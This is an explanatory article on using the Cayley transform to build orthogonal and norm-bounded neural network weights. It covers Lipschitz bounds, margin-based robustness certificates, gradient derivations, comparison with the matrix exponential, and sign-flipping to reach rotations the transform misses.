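# The Cayley transform for orthogonal and norm-bounded neural network weights, and its use in Lipschitz control

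## What orthogonal weights and Lipschitz bounds do

The Cayley transform, published by Arthur Cayley in 1846, is a formula for making orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Machine-learning researchers use the formula to train neural networks whose weights must satisfy a constraint exactly.

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of its adjustable numbers, the weights, are in matrices inside those layers. During training, a procedure called the optimizer changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on example data. An ordinary optimizer treats every weight as unconstrained, so a matrix that starts orthogonal will almost certainly not be orthogonal after one step. With the Cayley transform, the optimizer adjusts a separate, unconstrained matrix, and the transform turns that matrix into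 orthogonal weights.

Orthogonal weights keep signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through many layers, which helps training. They also help to provably limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Such a limit is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a network err.

### Matrices that keep lengths

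A matrix W maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the singular values of W. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5 doubles vectors along one axis and halves them along the other, so its spectral norm is 2.

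A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector x by Q preserves its length, because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². All singular values of Q are therefore 1.

Many layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so their weight matrices are rectangular. A tall matrix U is semi-orthogonal if its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another (UᵀU = I). Such a matrix preserves length, by the same argument as before. A wide matrix is semi-orthogonal if its rows have that property (UUᵀ = I). It cannot preserve every length, because it maps a larger space into a smaller one and sends some directions to zero. For example, the one-row matrix (1, 0) keeps the first coordinate of a vector and drops the second. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) calls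 the wide case "merely non-expansive".

A skew-symmetric matrix A satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so its diagonal is zero and each entry above the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image below. Such matrices are easy to construct, since B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric for any square matrix B. The Cayley transform maps a skew-symmetric matrix A to Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

### From one layer to a deep network

A function f has Lipschitz bound L if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. A function with bound 1 is called 1-Lipschitz. For a layer f(x) = Wx + b, the difference f(x) − f(y) equals W(x − y), so the smallest valid bound is the spectral norm of W.

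Bounds multiply when functions follow one another. If f has bound L₁ and g has bound L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − y‖.

Repeating the argument layer by layer bounds the whole network by the product of the bounds of its parts, including the activations, the nonlinear functions applied between matrices. Most common activations don't increase this product. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists a bound of 1 for several of them and 1/4 for the sigmoid, but about 1.13 for the popular GELU. Where a network adds two branches, their bounds add as well. A residual layer, which computes x + g(x), can therefore have a bound of 2 even when g is 1-Lipschitz.

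Small departures from a norm of 1 compound quickly with depth. Ten layers of norm 1.1, with 1-Lipschitz activations between them, have a Lipschitz bound of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59, while ten layers of norm 0.9 have a bound of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At a hundred layers the bounds are roughly 13,800 and 0.00003. A signal may explode in the first network, but it must shrink in the second and vanishes with enough layers.

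The same thing happens to the gradient, the list of derivatives that tells the optimizer how to change each weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works back from the output, multiplying at each layer by the transpose of that layer's matrix of derivatives. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. So in the network of norm-0.9 layers, the gradient keeps at most 35% of its length after ten layers, and the earliest layers of a very deep version would hardly learn. Square matrices whose singular values are all 1 preserve the length of any vector they multiply, no matter how many layers there are.

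The product bound is always valid, but it can be far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) studied a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained in the usual way. Their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Square orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, so the alignment of successive layers does not matter, and any remaining looseness in the bound comes from the activations.

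### Why the activation matters too

A gradient passing back through a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot grow, but it can shrink, and over many layers it usually does. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) defines a property that prevents this. A layer with matrix of derivatives J is gradient norm preserving if ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every vector g. This is equivalent to JJᵀ = I, so a square J must be orthogonal and a rectangular J must be wide. Tall semi-orthogonal matrices preserve the norm of signals going forward, wide ones preserve the norm of gradients going back, and only square ones do both.

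ReLU, the most familiar activation, fails the test. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Given the pair (−1, 3), it returns (0, 3), and the gradient for the first entry becomes zero in the backward pass. Besides slowing training, this limits which functions the network can represent. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered networks with weights of spectral norm at most 1 and any 1-Lipschitz activation that, like ReLU, is monotonic and acts on each number separately. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. No network of this kind can therefore represent the absolute value |x|, however deep it is, because |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not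 linear.

Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that splits its inputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, which puts the larger number of each pair first, so (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). Sorting only reorders the entries, so its matrix of derivatives is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal, and backpropagation through it preserves the gradient's norm.

A two-layer example shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. The first layer multiplies a single number x by a tall semi-orthogonal matrix to give the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin turns this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and multiplying by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which is also semi-orthogonal, gives exactly |x|. With ReLU and the row (1/√2, 1/√2) instead, the output is |x|/2, which has the right shape but half the slope.

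Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger 2019 experiment. They trained networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real images and an image generator's output. This distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each estimate was a lower bound on the true distance, so higher estimates were better.

| Convolutions | With ReLU | With MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest singular value controlled | 7.06 | 7.39 |
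| Orthogonal | 8.28 | 9.91 |

MaxMin added little where the weights could still shrink the gradient, and much more where they could not.

Later work has narrowed the case against ReLU. *Approximation Theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) shows that residual networks built to be 1-Lipschitz can, with ReLU, approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). With a single weight of 1 and no bias, one residual layer design in the tutorial computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The limit in the earlier theorem therefore applies to plain stacks of layers, not to residual networks like these. However, the approximation results cover only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

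Tsuzuku and colleagues objected to fixing every singular value at 1. They argued that it stops a weight matrix from discarding useless features of the input, which adversarial examples may exploit. Anil and colleagues partly answered this objection by proving that if a norm-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced by one with all singular values equal to 1 without changing the network's function. But the best classifier for a given task may not have such a gradient, so the objection still partly holds. It is weaker for wide layers, which discard some input directions anyway.

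### From a margin to a guarantee

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin M is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed how to use this margin to guarantee that sufficiently small changes to the input won't change the predicted class.

Change the input by a perturbation δ. If the network has Lipschitz bound L, the list of scores moves by some vector Δ no longer than L‖δ‖. The worst case for the winner splits this movement evenly, so that the winner's score falls by ‖Δ‖/√2 while one rival's rises by the same amount. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·‖Δ‖, and it is still at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction cannot change as long as

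‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

If L = 1 and the margin is 0.30, the safe radius is 0.30/1.414 ≈ 0.212. Li and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, and this input passes. It does not pass at 72/255 ≈ 0.282, which would require a margin of about 0.40. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of 36/255 changes each by only about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255.

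A large margin doesn't guarantee a large radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, so the radius doesn't change. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

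Computing the margin certificate takes a single run of the network. Exact verification of a general ReLU network is NP-complete, so it is impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing, another popular method, classifies many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. The margin certificate proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with a safe radius of at least a stated size.

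### Penalty, projection or parameterization

These properties hold only if the weights continue to satisfy their constraints during training. One way to encourage orthogonality is to add a penalty to the training error, typically a multiple of the summed squares of the entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero when W has orthonormal columns. Parseval networks, a 2017 design that Luo and colleagues describe, use this approach. Brau and colleagues point out that, with the right step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone is the same as a known algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Two steps take a singular value of 0.9 to 0.9855 and then to 0.9997. In training, however, the penalty competes with the error, and the weights settle close to the constraint without meeting it. *Distributed Retraction-Free and Communication-Efficient Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2025) notes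 that too small a penalty coefficient does not enforce orthogonality, while a larger one can make training unstable and force smaller steps. Small deviations also multiply across layers, so a hundred layers of norm 1.01 have a combined Lipschitz bound of 2.70.

Projection moves the weights back onto the constraint after the optimizer takes its step. A refined version first removes the part of the step that points away from the constraint, so only a small correction is needed. OrthMuon, from *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), adds such a correction to Muon, an existing optimizer, using only matrix products. In a language model of 1.3 billion parameters it ran at 98% of Muon's speed, so computing time is much less of a concern than it used to be, at least for plain matrices. Convolutions are harder, and Brau and colleagues know of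 no correction of this type that acts directly on a convolution's weights and keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz.

Direct parameterization enforces the constraint without changing the optimizer. It trains unconstrained parameters θ and computes the weights as W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a smooth map whose output always satisfies the constraint. Backpropagation runs through Φ like any other part of the network. Every training step has to evaluate and differentiate Φ, but after training W can usually be computed once and stored. Li and colleagues found some early evidence for this approach when they rescaled weights to a spectral norm of 1, which worked better inside the network than after each update. Anil and colleagues also worked inside the network, using an iterative Φ. They ran it for two or three iterations per pass, then for fifteen or more at the end of training to tighten the bound. The Cayley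 transform gives an orthogonal matrix without iteration, up to rounding error, but requires a matrix inverse.

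## Making a square orthogonal matrix from free parameters

Start with any n×n matrix B of unconstrained numbers. Subtract its transpose to get the skew-symmetric matrix A = B − Bᵀ, and return

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Except for one family of rotation matrices, the Cayley formula produces each rotation matrix from exactly one skew-symmetric matrix, which makes it useful as a parameterization. Gallier (2018) credits this result to Cayley in *Remarks on the Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices*.

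### Why the result is always orthogonal

The formula needs I + A to have an inverse, whatever numbers the optimizer has put into B. For any vector x, the number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. Ax is therefore perpendicular to x, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖(I + A)x‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖² = ‖(I − A)x‖².

So I + A never shortens a vector. It therefore cannot send a nonzero vector to zero, so it is invertible, and its inverse never lengthens a vector.

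The same line shows that Q preserves length. Given any x, let y = (I + A)⁻¹x. Then Qx = (I − A)y, which has the same length as (I + A)y, and that is x. The algebra agrees. Since (I + A)(I − A) and (I − A)(I + A) both equal I − A², the two factors commute, and

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = (I − A)⁻¹(I − A)(I + A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I.

Papers write the transform in several ways. Helfrich, Willmott and Ye (2018), in *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform*, put the inverse first, which makes no difference because the factors commute. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) reverses the signs, which gives Qᵀ instead of Q, and Luo and colleagues also halve the skew-symmetric matrix. Every version reaches the same set of matrices, but copying A from one program into another may change Q.

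### Counting the parameters and going back

The entries above the diagonal determine the rest of A, so A has n(n−1)/2 independent entries. This gives 1 for a 2×2 matrix, 3 for a 3×3 matrix and 130,816 for a 512×512 matrix. Orthogonal n×n matrices also have n(n−1)/2 degrees of freedom, because QᵀQ = I equates two symmetric matrices and so imposes n(n+1)/2 independent conditions on the n² entries of Q.

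A smooth parameterization with fewer parameters than the matrices have degrees of freedom cannot represent all of them. Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016) proved this for unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of orthogonal matrices, in *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks*. An n × n unitary matrix has n² degrees of freedom. An earlier design used only 7n parameters, so it could not represent all unitary matrices when n was greater than 7.

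B has more numbers than necessary, since adding any symmetric matrix to B leaves A unchanged. A program can therefore train only the upper triangle, as *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* points out. *A Constructive Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices and Applications to Optimization* (2026) shows how to encode any n×n orthogonal matrix as n(n−1)/2 real numbers and n signs, using O(n³) operations, and suggests using this encoding for compression. The signs are needed to cover the orthogonal matrices that the Cayley transform alone cannot produce.

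To recover A from Q, add the identity:

I + Q = (I + A)(I + A)⁻¹ + (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = 2(I + A)⁻¹.

Inverting both sides gives I + A = 2(I + Q)⁻¹, and therefore

A = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹.

The transform is its own inverse. *Trace map, Cayley transform and LS category of Lie groups* (2009) proves a more general version in which any orthogonal matrix can take the place of I. The inverse map is useful for starting training from an existing orthogonal matrix Q. It fails only if I + Q has no inverse, which happens when Q maps some nonzero vector to its negative.

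### Entries of A as rotation angles

For n = 2 there is one free number, a. Let A have a in the upper right corner and −a in the lower left. Multiplying out the formula gives

Q = 1/(1 + a²) · [[1 − a², −2a], [2a, 1 − a²]],

where each inner bracket is a row. With a = 0.5, the factor in front is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and Q is [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]]. This is the rotation whose cosine is 0.6 and whose sine is 0.8, a turn of about 53°. Half of that angle is 26.6°, and its tangent is 0.5, the number at the start. In general a = tan(θ/2), where θ is the angle of rotation.

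Larger matrices repeat this pattern in several planes at once. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. For a real skew-symmetric matrix every eigenvalue is zero or imaginary, so it has the form iλ, where i is the square root of −1 and λ is real. (Trockman and Kolter use this to prove that I + A is invertible, since 1 + iλ is never zero.) If Av = iλv, then

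Qv = (1 − iλ)/(1 + iλ) · v.

The numerator and denominator have the same absolute value, so the eigenvalue of Q lies on the unit circle. The numerator has angle −arctan λ and the denominator has angle arctan λ, so the eigenvalue has angle −2·arctan λ. Nonzero eigenvalues of A come in pairs, iλ and −iλ, and each pair corresponds to a plane that Q rotates by 2·arctan |λ|. Q leaves directions with λ = 0 unchanged, and there is always at least one such direction when n is odd.

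In three dimensions, the fixed direction is the axis of rotation. The three free numbers, suitably ordered and signed, form a vector along that axis with length tan(θ/2). *Camera Pose Revisited* (2026) uses this form to represent camera orientation.

### The gradient

Backpropagation provides G, the matrix of derivatives of the training error E with respect to the entries of Q. The optimizer needs the derivatives with respect to A. To get them without differentiating an inverse, write the transform as (I + A)Q = I − A and let A change by a small amount dA. The product rule gives

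dA·Q + (I + A)·dQ = −dA, so dQ = −(I + A)⁻¹ dA (I + Q).

The error changes by the sum of G_ij·dQ_ij over all entries, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of GᵀdQ. A trace doesn't change when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so this sum can be rearranged to isolate dA:

dE = −Σ V_ij·dA_ij, where V = ((I + A)⁻¹)ᵀ G (I + Qᵀ).

The entries of dA are not independent, because raising A_ij lowers A_ji by the same amount. Combining the two contributions gives

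∂E/∂A = Vᵀ − V.

Helfrich and colleagues use this formula but add a diagonal matrix of signs to handle the exceptions. The backward pass can reuse the inverse from the forward pass, so it only needs further matrix products. In practice, automatic differentiation software usually computes the backward pass.

The 2×2 example provides a check. Suppose the error is the lower left entry of Q, which is sin θ. At a = 0.5, the formula gives V₂₁ = 1.28 and V₁₂ = 0.32, so the derivative with respect to a is 1.28 − 0.32 = 0.96. Differentiating sin θ directly gives the same value, cos θ · 2/(1 + a²) = 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96.

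Substituting I + Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ into the expression for dQ makes it more symmetrical:

dQ = −2(I + A)⁻¹ dA (I + A)⁻¹.

Both outer factors are invertible, so dQ is zero only if dA is zero. The transform therefore creates no false stationary points, including minima. Wherever the gradient with respect to A is zero, the error is also stationary with respect to small rotations of Q. But both outer factors become small in planes where A has large eigenvalues, so Q hardly responds to changes in A there.

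### Why ordinary optimizers work

Sums and scalar multiples of skew-symmetric matrices are skew-symmetric. Since Vᵀ − V is skew-symmetric, the gradient step A − η(Vᵀ − V), with learning rate η, gives another valid A. Adding or scaling orthogonal matrices can give a matrix that isn't orthogonal. For example, the average of the orthogonal matrices I and −I is the zero matrix.

Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, dividing a running average of that parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Mirrored entries of A have opposite gradients with equal squares, so Adam moves them by opposite amounts and A remains skew-symmetric. When the program trains B or only the upper triangle, A remains skew-symmetric under any update.

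This parametrization changes the effects of the learning rate and weight decay. Plain gradient descent on B moves b_ij and b_ji by equal amounts in opposite directions, so A moves twice as far as it would if the optimizer trained A's upper triangle directly at the same learning rate. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, pulls Q towards the identity rather than zero.

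### Choosing the starting values

Setting A to zero gives Q = I, so the layer at first passes its input through unchanged. Training can start from there because the gradient is 2(Gᵀ − G), which is usually not zero. But all the eigenvalues of Q then start at 1.

Helfrich and colleagues got their best results by spreading the eigenvalues out. They set A to zero except for 2×2 blocks along the diagonal, each with s in one corner and −s in the opposite one, where

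s = √((1 − cos t)/(1 + cos t)) = tan(t/2)

and t is a random angle between 0° and 90°. Each block then rotates its own plane by exactly t, which spreads the eigenvalues evenly over the right half of the unit circle. Their matrix of signs moves a chosen number of them to the left half. Without the signs, sampling t up to nearly 180° would cover both halves, but at the cost of some very large entries. A rotation of 170° already needs s ≈ 11.4.

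The size of the free matrix also affects training. Trockman and Kolter found that their networks learned more easily when they wrote the free weights as g·V/‖V‖_F, where V is now a free array, ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and g is a separate trainable number. g then controls the size of A, and V controls its direction.

### Comparison with the matrix exponential

The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ..., also turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into an orthogonal one, because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is its inverse. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019), in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, proposed the exponential as a parameterization for network weights and showed how to train with it efficiently.

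The exponential reaches every rotation, including the half-turns that the Cayley transform misses, but it cannot reach orthogonal matrices that include a reflection. Rotations have determinant 1, and the other orthogonal matrices have determinant −1. The determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the trace of A, which is zero, so it is always 1. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) incorrectly describes the exponential as reaching all orthogonal matrices. The Cayley transform also produces only matrices with determinant 1, because I − A is the transpose of I + A and therefore has the same determinant.

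The matrix exponential maps many skew-symmetric matrices to the same rotation, because adding a full turn in any plane leaves the rotation unchanged. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio proved that it is one-to-one, with a smooth inverse, on a bounded region around zero whose image covers almost all rotations. In their experiments, training that began in this region never left it. The Cayley transform is one-to-one on all skew-symmetric matrices, so training doesn't have to stay within a particular region to avoid this redundancy.

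For small A, the Cayley transform and the matrix exponential nearly coincide. The Cayley transform is the simplest Padé approximant of the exponential (an approximation by a ratio of polynomials), and in the convention used here Q matches exp(−2A) through the A² term. *projUNN* (2022) notes that Padé approximants with numerator and denominator of equal degree give exactly orthogonal matrices, whereas truncating the power series does not.

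They separate as the angle grows. The table follows a single plane in which A has eigenvalues ±iλ.

| λ | Angle from Cayley | Angle from exp(−2A) | Extra turn from Cayley when λ rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.4° | 11.5° | 1.13° |
| 0.5 | 53.1° | 57.3° | 0.92° |
| 1 | 90° | 114.6° | 0.57° |
| 1.5 | 112.6° | 171.9° | 0.35° |
| 10 | 168.6° | 3 full turns and 65.9° | 0.01° |

The exponential adds about 1.15° per step in every row. With the Cayley transform, the angle θ changes with λ at a rate of 2/(1 + λ²), which equals 1 + cos θ. This factor slows plain gradient descent twice, because it scales both the gradient with respect to λ and the change in angle that each step produces. At λ = 10, the angle moves about 10,000 times more slowly than near zero for the same slope of the error with respect to θ. Adam largely cancels the first reduction by rescaling the gradient, but the second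 still slows the angle by a factor of about 100.

The exponential takes more computation than the Cayley transform, though the time for both grows as n³. The Cayley transform needs one inverse. A standard method for the exponential divides A by 2ᵏ to make it small, applies a Padé approximant, which also involves an inverse, and squares the result k times. For the gradient, Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio also compute the exponential of a 2n×2n matrix. They noticed no slowdown in a recurrent network of size 512 compared with having no orthogonality constraint. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step of a sequence, so computing that matrix once per batch is a small part of the work. The extra computation is a larger share of the work in a layer that uses its matrix only once per input.

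The block initialization can also be used with the exponential, but the same s gives a different angle. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio tried sampling s uniformly from −π to π, which covers the whole circle. Helfrich and colleagues' formula sometimes worked better, even though under the exponential it produces rotations of at most 1 radian, or 57°.

### Defining a weight or updating one

The Cayley transform has a second use in training, which is easy to confuse with the first. Instead of computing the weight from A, a program can store an orthogonal matrix W and use the transform to rotate it a little at each step:

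W_new = (I + (η/2)S)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)S) W, where S = GWᵀ − WGᵀ.

G is now the gradient with respect to W. S is skew-symmetric, so the product of the first two factors is orthogonal, and multiplying it by W gives another orthogonal matrix. For small η, the step is approximately W − ηSW, which lowers the error unless S is zero. Wisdom and colleagues trained the unitary matrices of recurrent networks in this way. Their paper gives S as GᴴW − WᴴG (where H marks the conjugate transpose), which is incorrect for an update that multiplies W from the left. For real matrices at W = I, it has the wrong sign, so a step would increase the error.

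Jiang and Dai (2013), in *A Framework of Constraint Preserving Update Schemes for Optimization on Stiefel Manifold*, attribute the Cayley update to Nishimori and Akaho, and credit Wen and Yin with an equivalent form that takes less computation. Wen and Yin's form applies to tall matrices with n rows and p orthonormal columns, and inverts a 2p×2p matrix instead of an n×n one. With 1,000 rows and 10 columns, the matrix to invert is 20×20 instead of 1,000×1,000, but for square matrices this form saves no computation. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents the Cayley map as a substitute for the exponential that reduces the computation in each update.

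Updating W directly requires a modified optimizer. *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform* (Li, Li and Todorovic, 2020) adapts both momentum and Adam. Momentum carries over part of the previous step, but a direction that preserved orthogonality at the old matrix generally does not do so at the new one, so the method projects it again at each step. It also replaces Adam's separate learning rate for each entry with one for the whole matrix. Parameterizing W by A lets standard optimizers work unchanged, but their steps are steepest with respect to A rather than the rotation itself.

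The parameterization also keeps rounding errors from building up. It computes Q afresh from A, so each Q has only the error of one calculation, whereas repeated updates multiply a stored matrix thousands of times and accumulate error. Helfrich and colleagues trained recurrent networks of both kinds, with 512 units each, on images of handwritten digits and measured how far WᵀW was from I after each pass through the data. The distance grew for the updated matrix but stayed at the level of rounding error for the parameterized one.

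Unlike the parameterization, the update can reach any rotation of the starting matrix, because its steps add up. Each step is a small rotation relative to the current W, in the range where the rotation angle is nearly proportional to the size of the transform's input. Two successive quarter-turns, for example, make a half-turn, which the parameterization could produce only with an infinitely large A.

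## Orthogonal matrices the transform cannot reach

The Cayley transform never produces an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. Such a matrix Q maps some nonzero vector v to −v, so I + Q maps v to zero and is not invertible. But every Q that the transform produces satisfies I + Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹, which is always invertible.

The Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. This rules out every reflection, because a reflection reverses the direction perpendicular to its mirror. It also rules out every other orthogonal matrix with determinant −1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. For a real orthogonal matrix, the non-real eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs with product 1, and the real ones are 1 or −1. A determinant of −1 therefore requires an odd number of eigenvalues equal to −1. The transform also cannot reach rotations that make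 a half-turn in at least one plane, which have determinant 1 and a positive even number of eigenvalues equal to −1.

The transform cannot produce some very simple matrices, such as the one that swaps two coordinates, which is a reflection because it sends (1, −1) to (−1, 1). It can produce the matrix that cycles three coordinates, which is a rotation by 120°, from a matrix A whose off-diagonal entries are all 1 or −1.

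### Half-turns are near, reflections are far

The transform can get arbitrarily close to a half-turn. *Generalized Left-Localized Cayley Parametrization for Optimization with Orthogonality Constraints* (2023) proves this by replacing each half-turn with a turn of slightly more than 180°.

The Cayley transform produces only rotations, which have determinant 1, so it cannot come close to an orthogonal matrix U with determinant −1. For any rotation R, the matrix UᵀR also has determinant −1, so it has an eigenvalue of −1, and some vector v of length 1 satisfies Rv = −Uv. R and U send v to opposite points, a distance of 2 apart, so they differ by 2 in spectral norm, the most that two orthogonal matrices can. Small training steps cannot lead from a rotation to an orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 either, because the determinant would have to jump from 1 to −1.

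A must have large entries to produce a rotation close to a half-turn. Helfrich and colleagues give a 2×2 example with eigenvalues of about −0.99999 ± 0.00447i, a rotation of 179.74°. The free number a in A is then about 447. At that value, the angle changes with a at a rate of only 2/(1 + a²) ≈ 0.00001 radians per unit, so raising a by 1 turns the matrix by less than a thousandth of a degree. Helfrich and colleagues expect gradient descent to learn such a matrix "very slowly, if at all". Adam typically moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so at a learning rate of 0.001 it would need some 447,000 steps to bring a from zero to 447.

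A moderate value of a is enough to approximate a half-turn. The spectral-norm distance from the exact half-turn is 2/√(1 + a²), which is about 0.1 at a = 20.

Large orthogonal matrices are more likely to have eigenvalues close to −1. The eigenvalues of a random rotation are spaced almost evenly around the unit circle. In a 512×512 matrix they are about 0.7° apart, so at least one pair usually lies within 1° of −1, and A then has an eigenvalue larger than 100 in absolute value.

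### Flipping signs

The usual repair is to multiply by a diagonal matrix D whose diagonal entries are all 1 or −1:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹D.

Multiplying an orthogonal matrix U by D reverses the signs of some of its columns. To represent U, we choose D so that UD has no eigenvalue of −1, find the A whose Cayley transform is UD, and multiply by D again, which restores U because D² = I. In the 2×2 example, D = −I turns the rotation of 179.74° into one of −0.26°, and a falls from 447 to −1/447.

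A suitable D always exists. Mitamura and Tanaka (2023), in *Minimum upper bound of the Cayley transform of an orthogonal matrix*, credit this result to William Kahan, although Gallier found it as an exercise in a 1960 textbook by Richard Bellman. Kahan's proof amounts to averaging the determinant of I + UD over all 2ⁿ choices of D. The average is 1, so at least one D gives a nonzero determinant.

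Kahan also asked how small the entries of A could be. O'Dorney proved in 2014 that some D keeps them all between −1 and 1. Coope had already proved the same bound in *On calculating generalized Cayley transforms of bounded norm* (2009).

The bound follows from choosing the D that makes the determinant of I + UD largest. Reversing the signs in columns i and j of D multiplies this determinant by a_ij², the square of the corresponding entry of A. If any entry of A were larger than 1 in absolute value, reversing the corresponding two signs would make the determinant larger, contradicting the choice of D.

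Changing signs alone cannot lower the bound below 1. Multiplying the matrix that swaps two coordinates by any sign matrix D gives either a reflection, which the transform cannot reach, or a quarter-turn, for which the off-diagonal entry a is 1 or −1. Mitamura and Tanaka lower the bound to √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 by letting D also reorder the columns, and show that no smaller bound holds for all orthogonal matrices.

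A large matrix can come close to the gap even when its entries are small, however. If a 512×512 matrix A has 1 everywhere above the diagonal and −1 everywhere below it, its largest eigenvalue is about 326 in absolute value, and Q rotates one plane by 179.65°. The rotation in that plane still changes very slowly as A changes.

Gallier shows that every rotation can also be written without signs, as the square of a single Cayley transform, because a half-turn is two quarter-turns. The angle becomes 4·arctan a, which reaches 180° at a = 1, where its derivative with respect to a is still 2. Squaring takes one more matrix product and cannot produce matrices with determinant −1.

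### Computing D for a given matrix

*A Constructive Cayley Representation of Orthogonal Matrices and Applications to Optimization* describes how to choose the signs one at a time during Gaussian elimination, which clears the entries below the diagonal column by column. This avoids trying all 2ⁿ sign patterns, which is infeasible for a large matrix.

The method works on U + D, whose determinant has the same absolute value as that of I + UD. It gives d₁ the same sign as the top left entry of U, so that their sum is at least 1 in absolute value. It then clears the rest of the first column, which changes the other diagonal entries, and gives d₂ the same sign as the new second diagonal entry. After n steps, the determinant is the product of n numbers that are each at least 1 in absolute value. The procedure takes O(n³) operations, like a matrix inverse.

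For the swap of two coordinates, the top left entry is 0, so d₁ can have either sign. With d₁ = 1, elimination changes the second diagonal entry from 0 to −1, so d₂ = −1 and the resulting matrix is a quarter-turn.

The paper derives a bound on A from the determinant of I + UD. No eigenvalue of I + UD is larger than 2 in absolute value, so if their product, the determinant, is at least 1, the smallest is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. No eigenvalue of A is therefore larger than 1 + 2ⁿ. O'Dorney's bound on the entries is much stronger, because it limits the eigenvalues to n − 1. For n = 10 the two limits are 1,025 and 9, and for n = 512 they are about 10¹⁵⁴ and 511. The paper notes that its bound is not the best possible and recommends the method for small to moderate matrices.

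It also calls O'Dorney's proof non-constructive and leaves open whether O(n³) operations are enough to find a D that meets O'Dorney's bound. It does not cite Coope, who reported an efficient and reliable way to compute such a D. The two statements are compatible if Coope's method can take more than O(n³) operations.

A slightly looser bound is possible in that many operations. The procedure starts with the D from elimination and reverses a pair of signs whenever an entry of A exceeds 1.1 in absolute value. Each reversal multiplies the determinant by at least 1.21. Since the determinant starts at 1 or more and cannot exceed 2ⁿ, the procedure stops after fewer than 4n reversals. Each update of A takes O(n²) operations.

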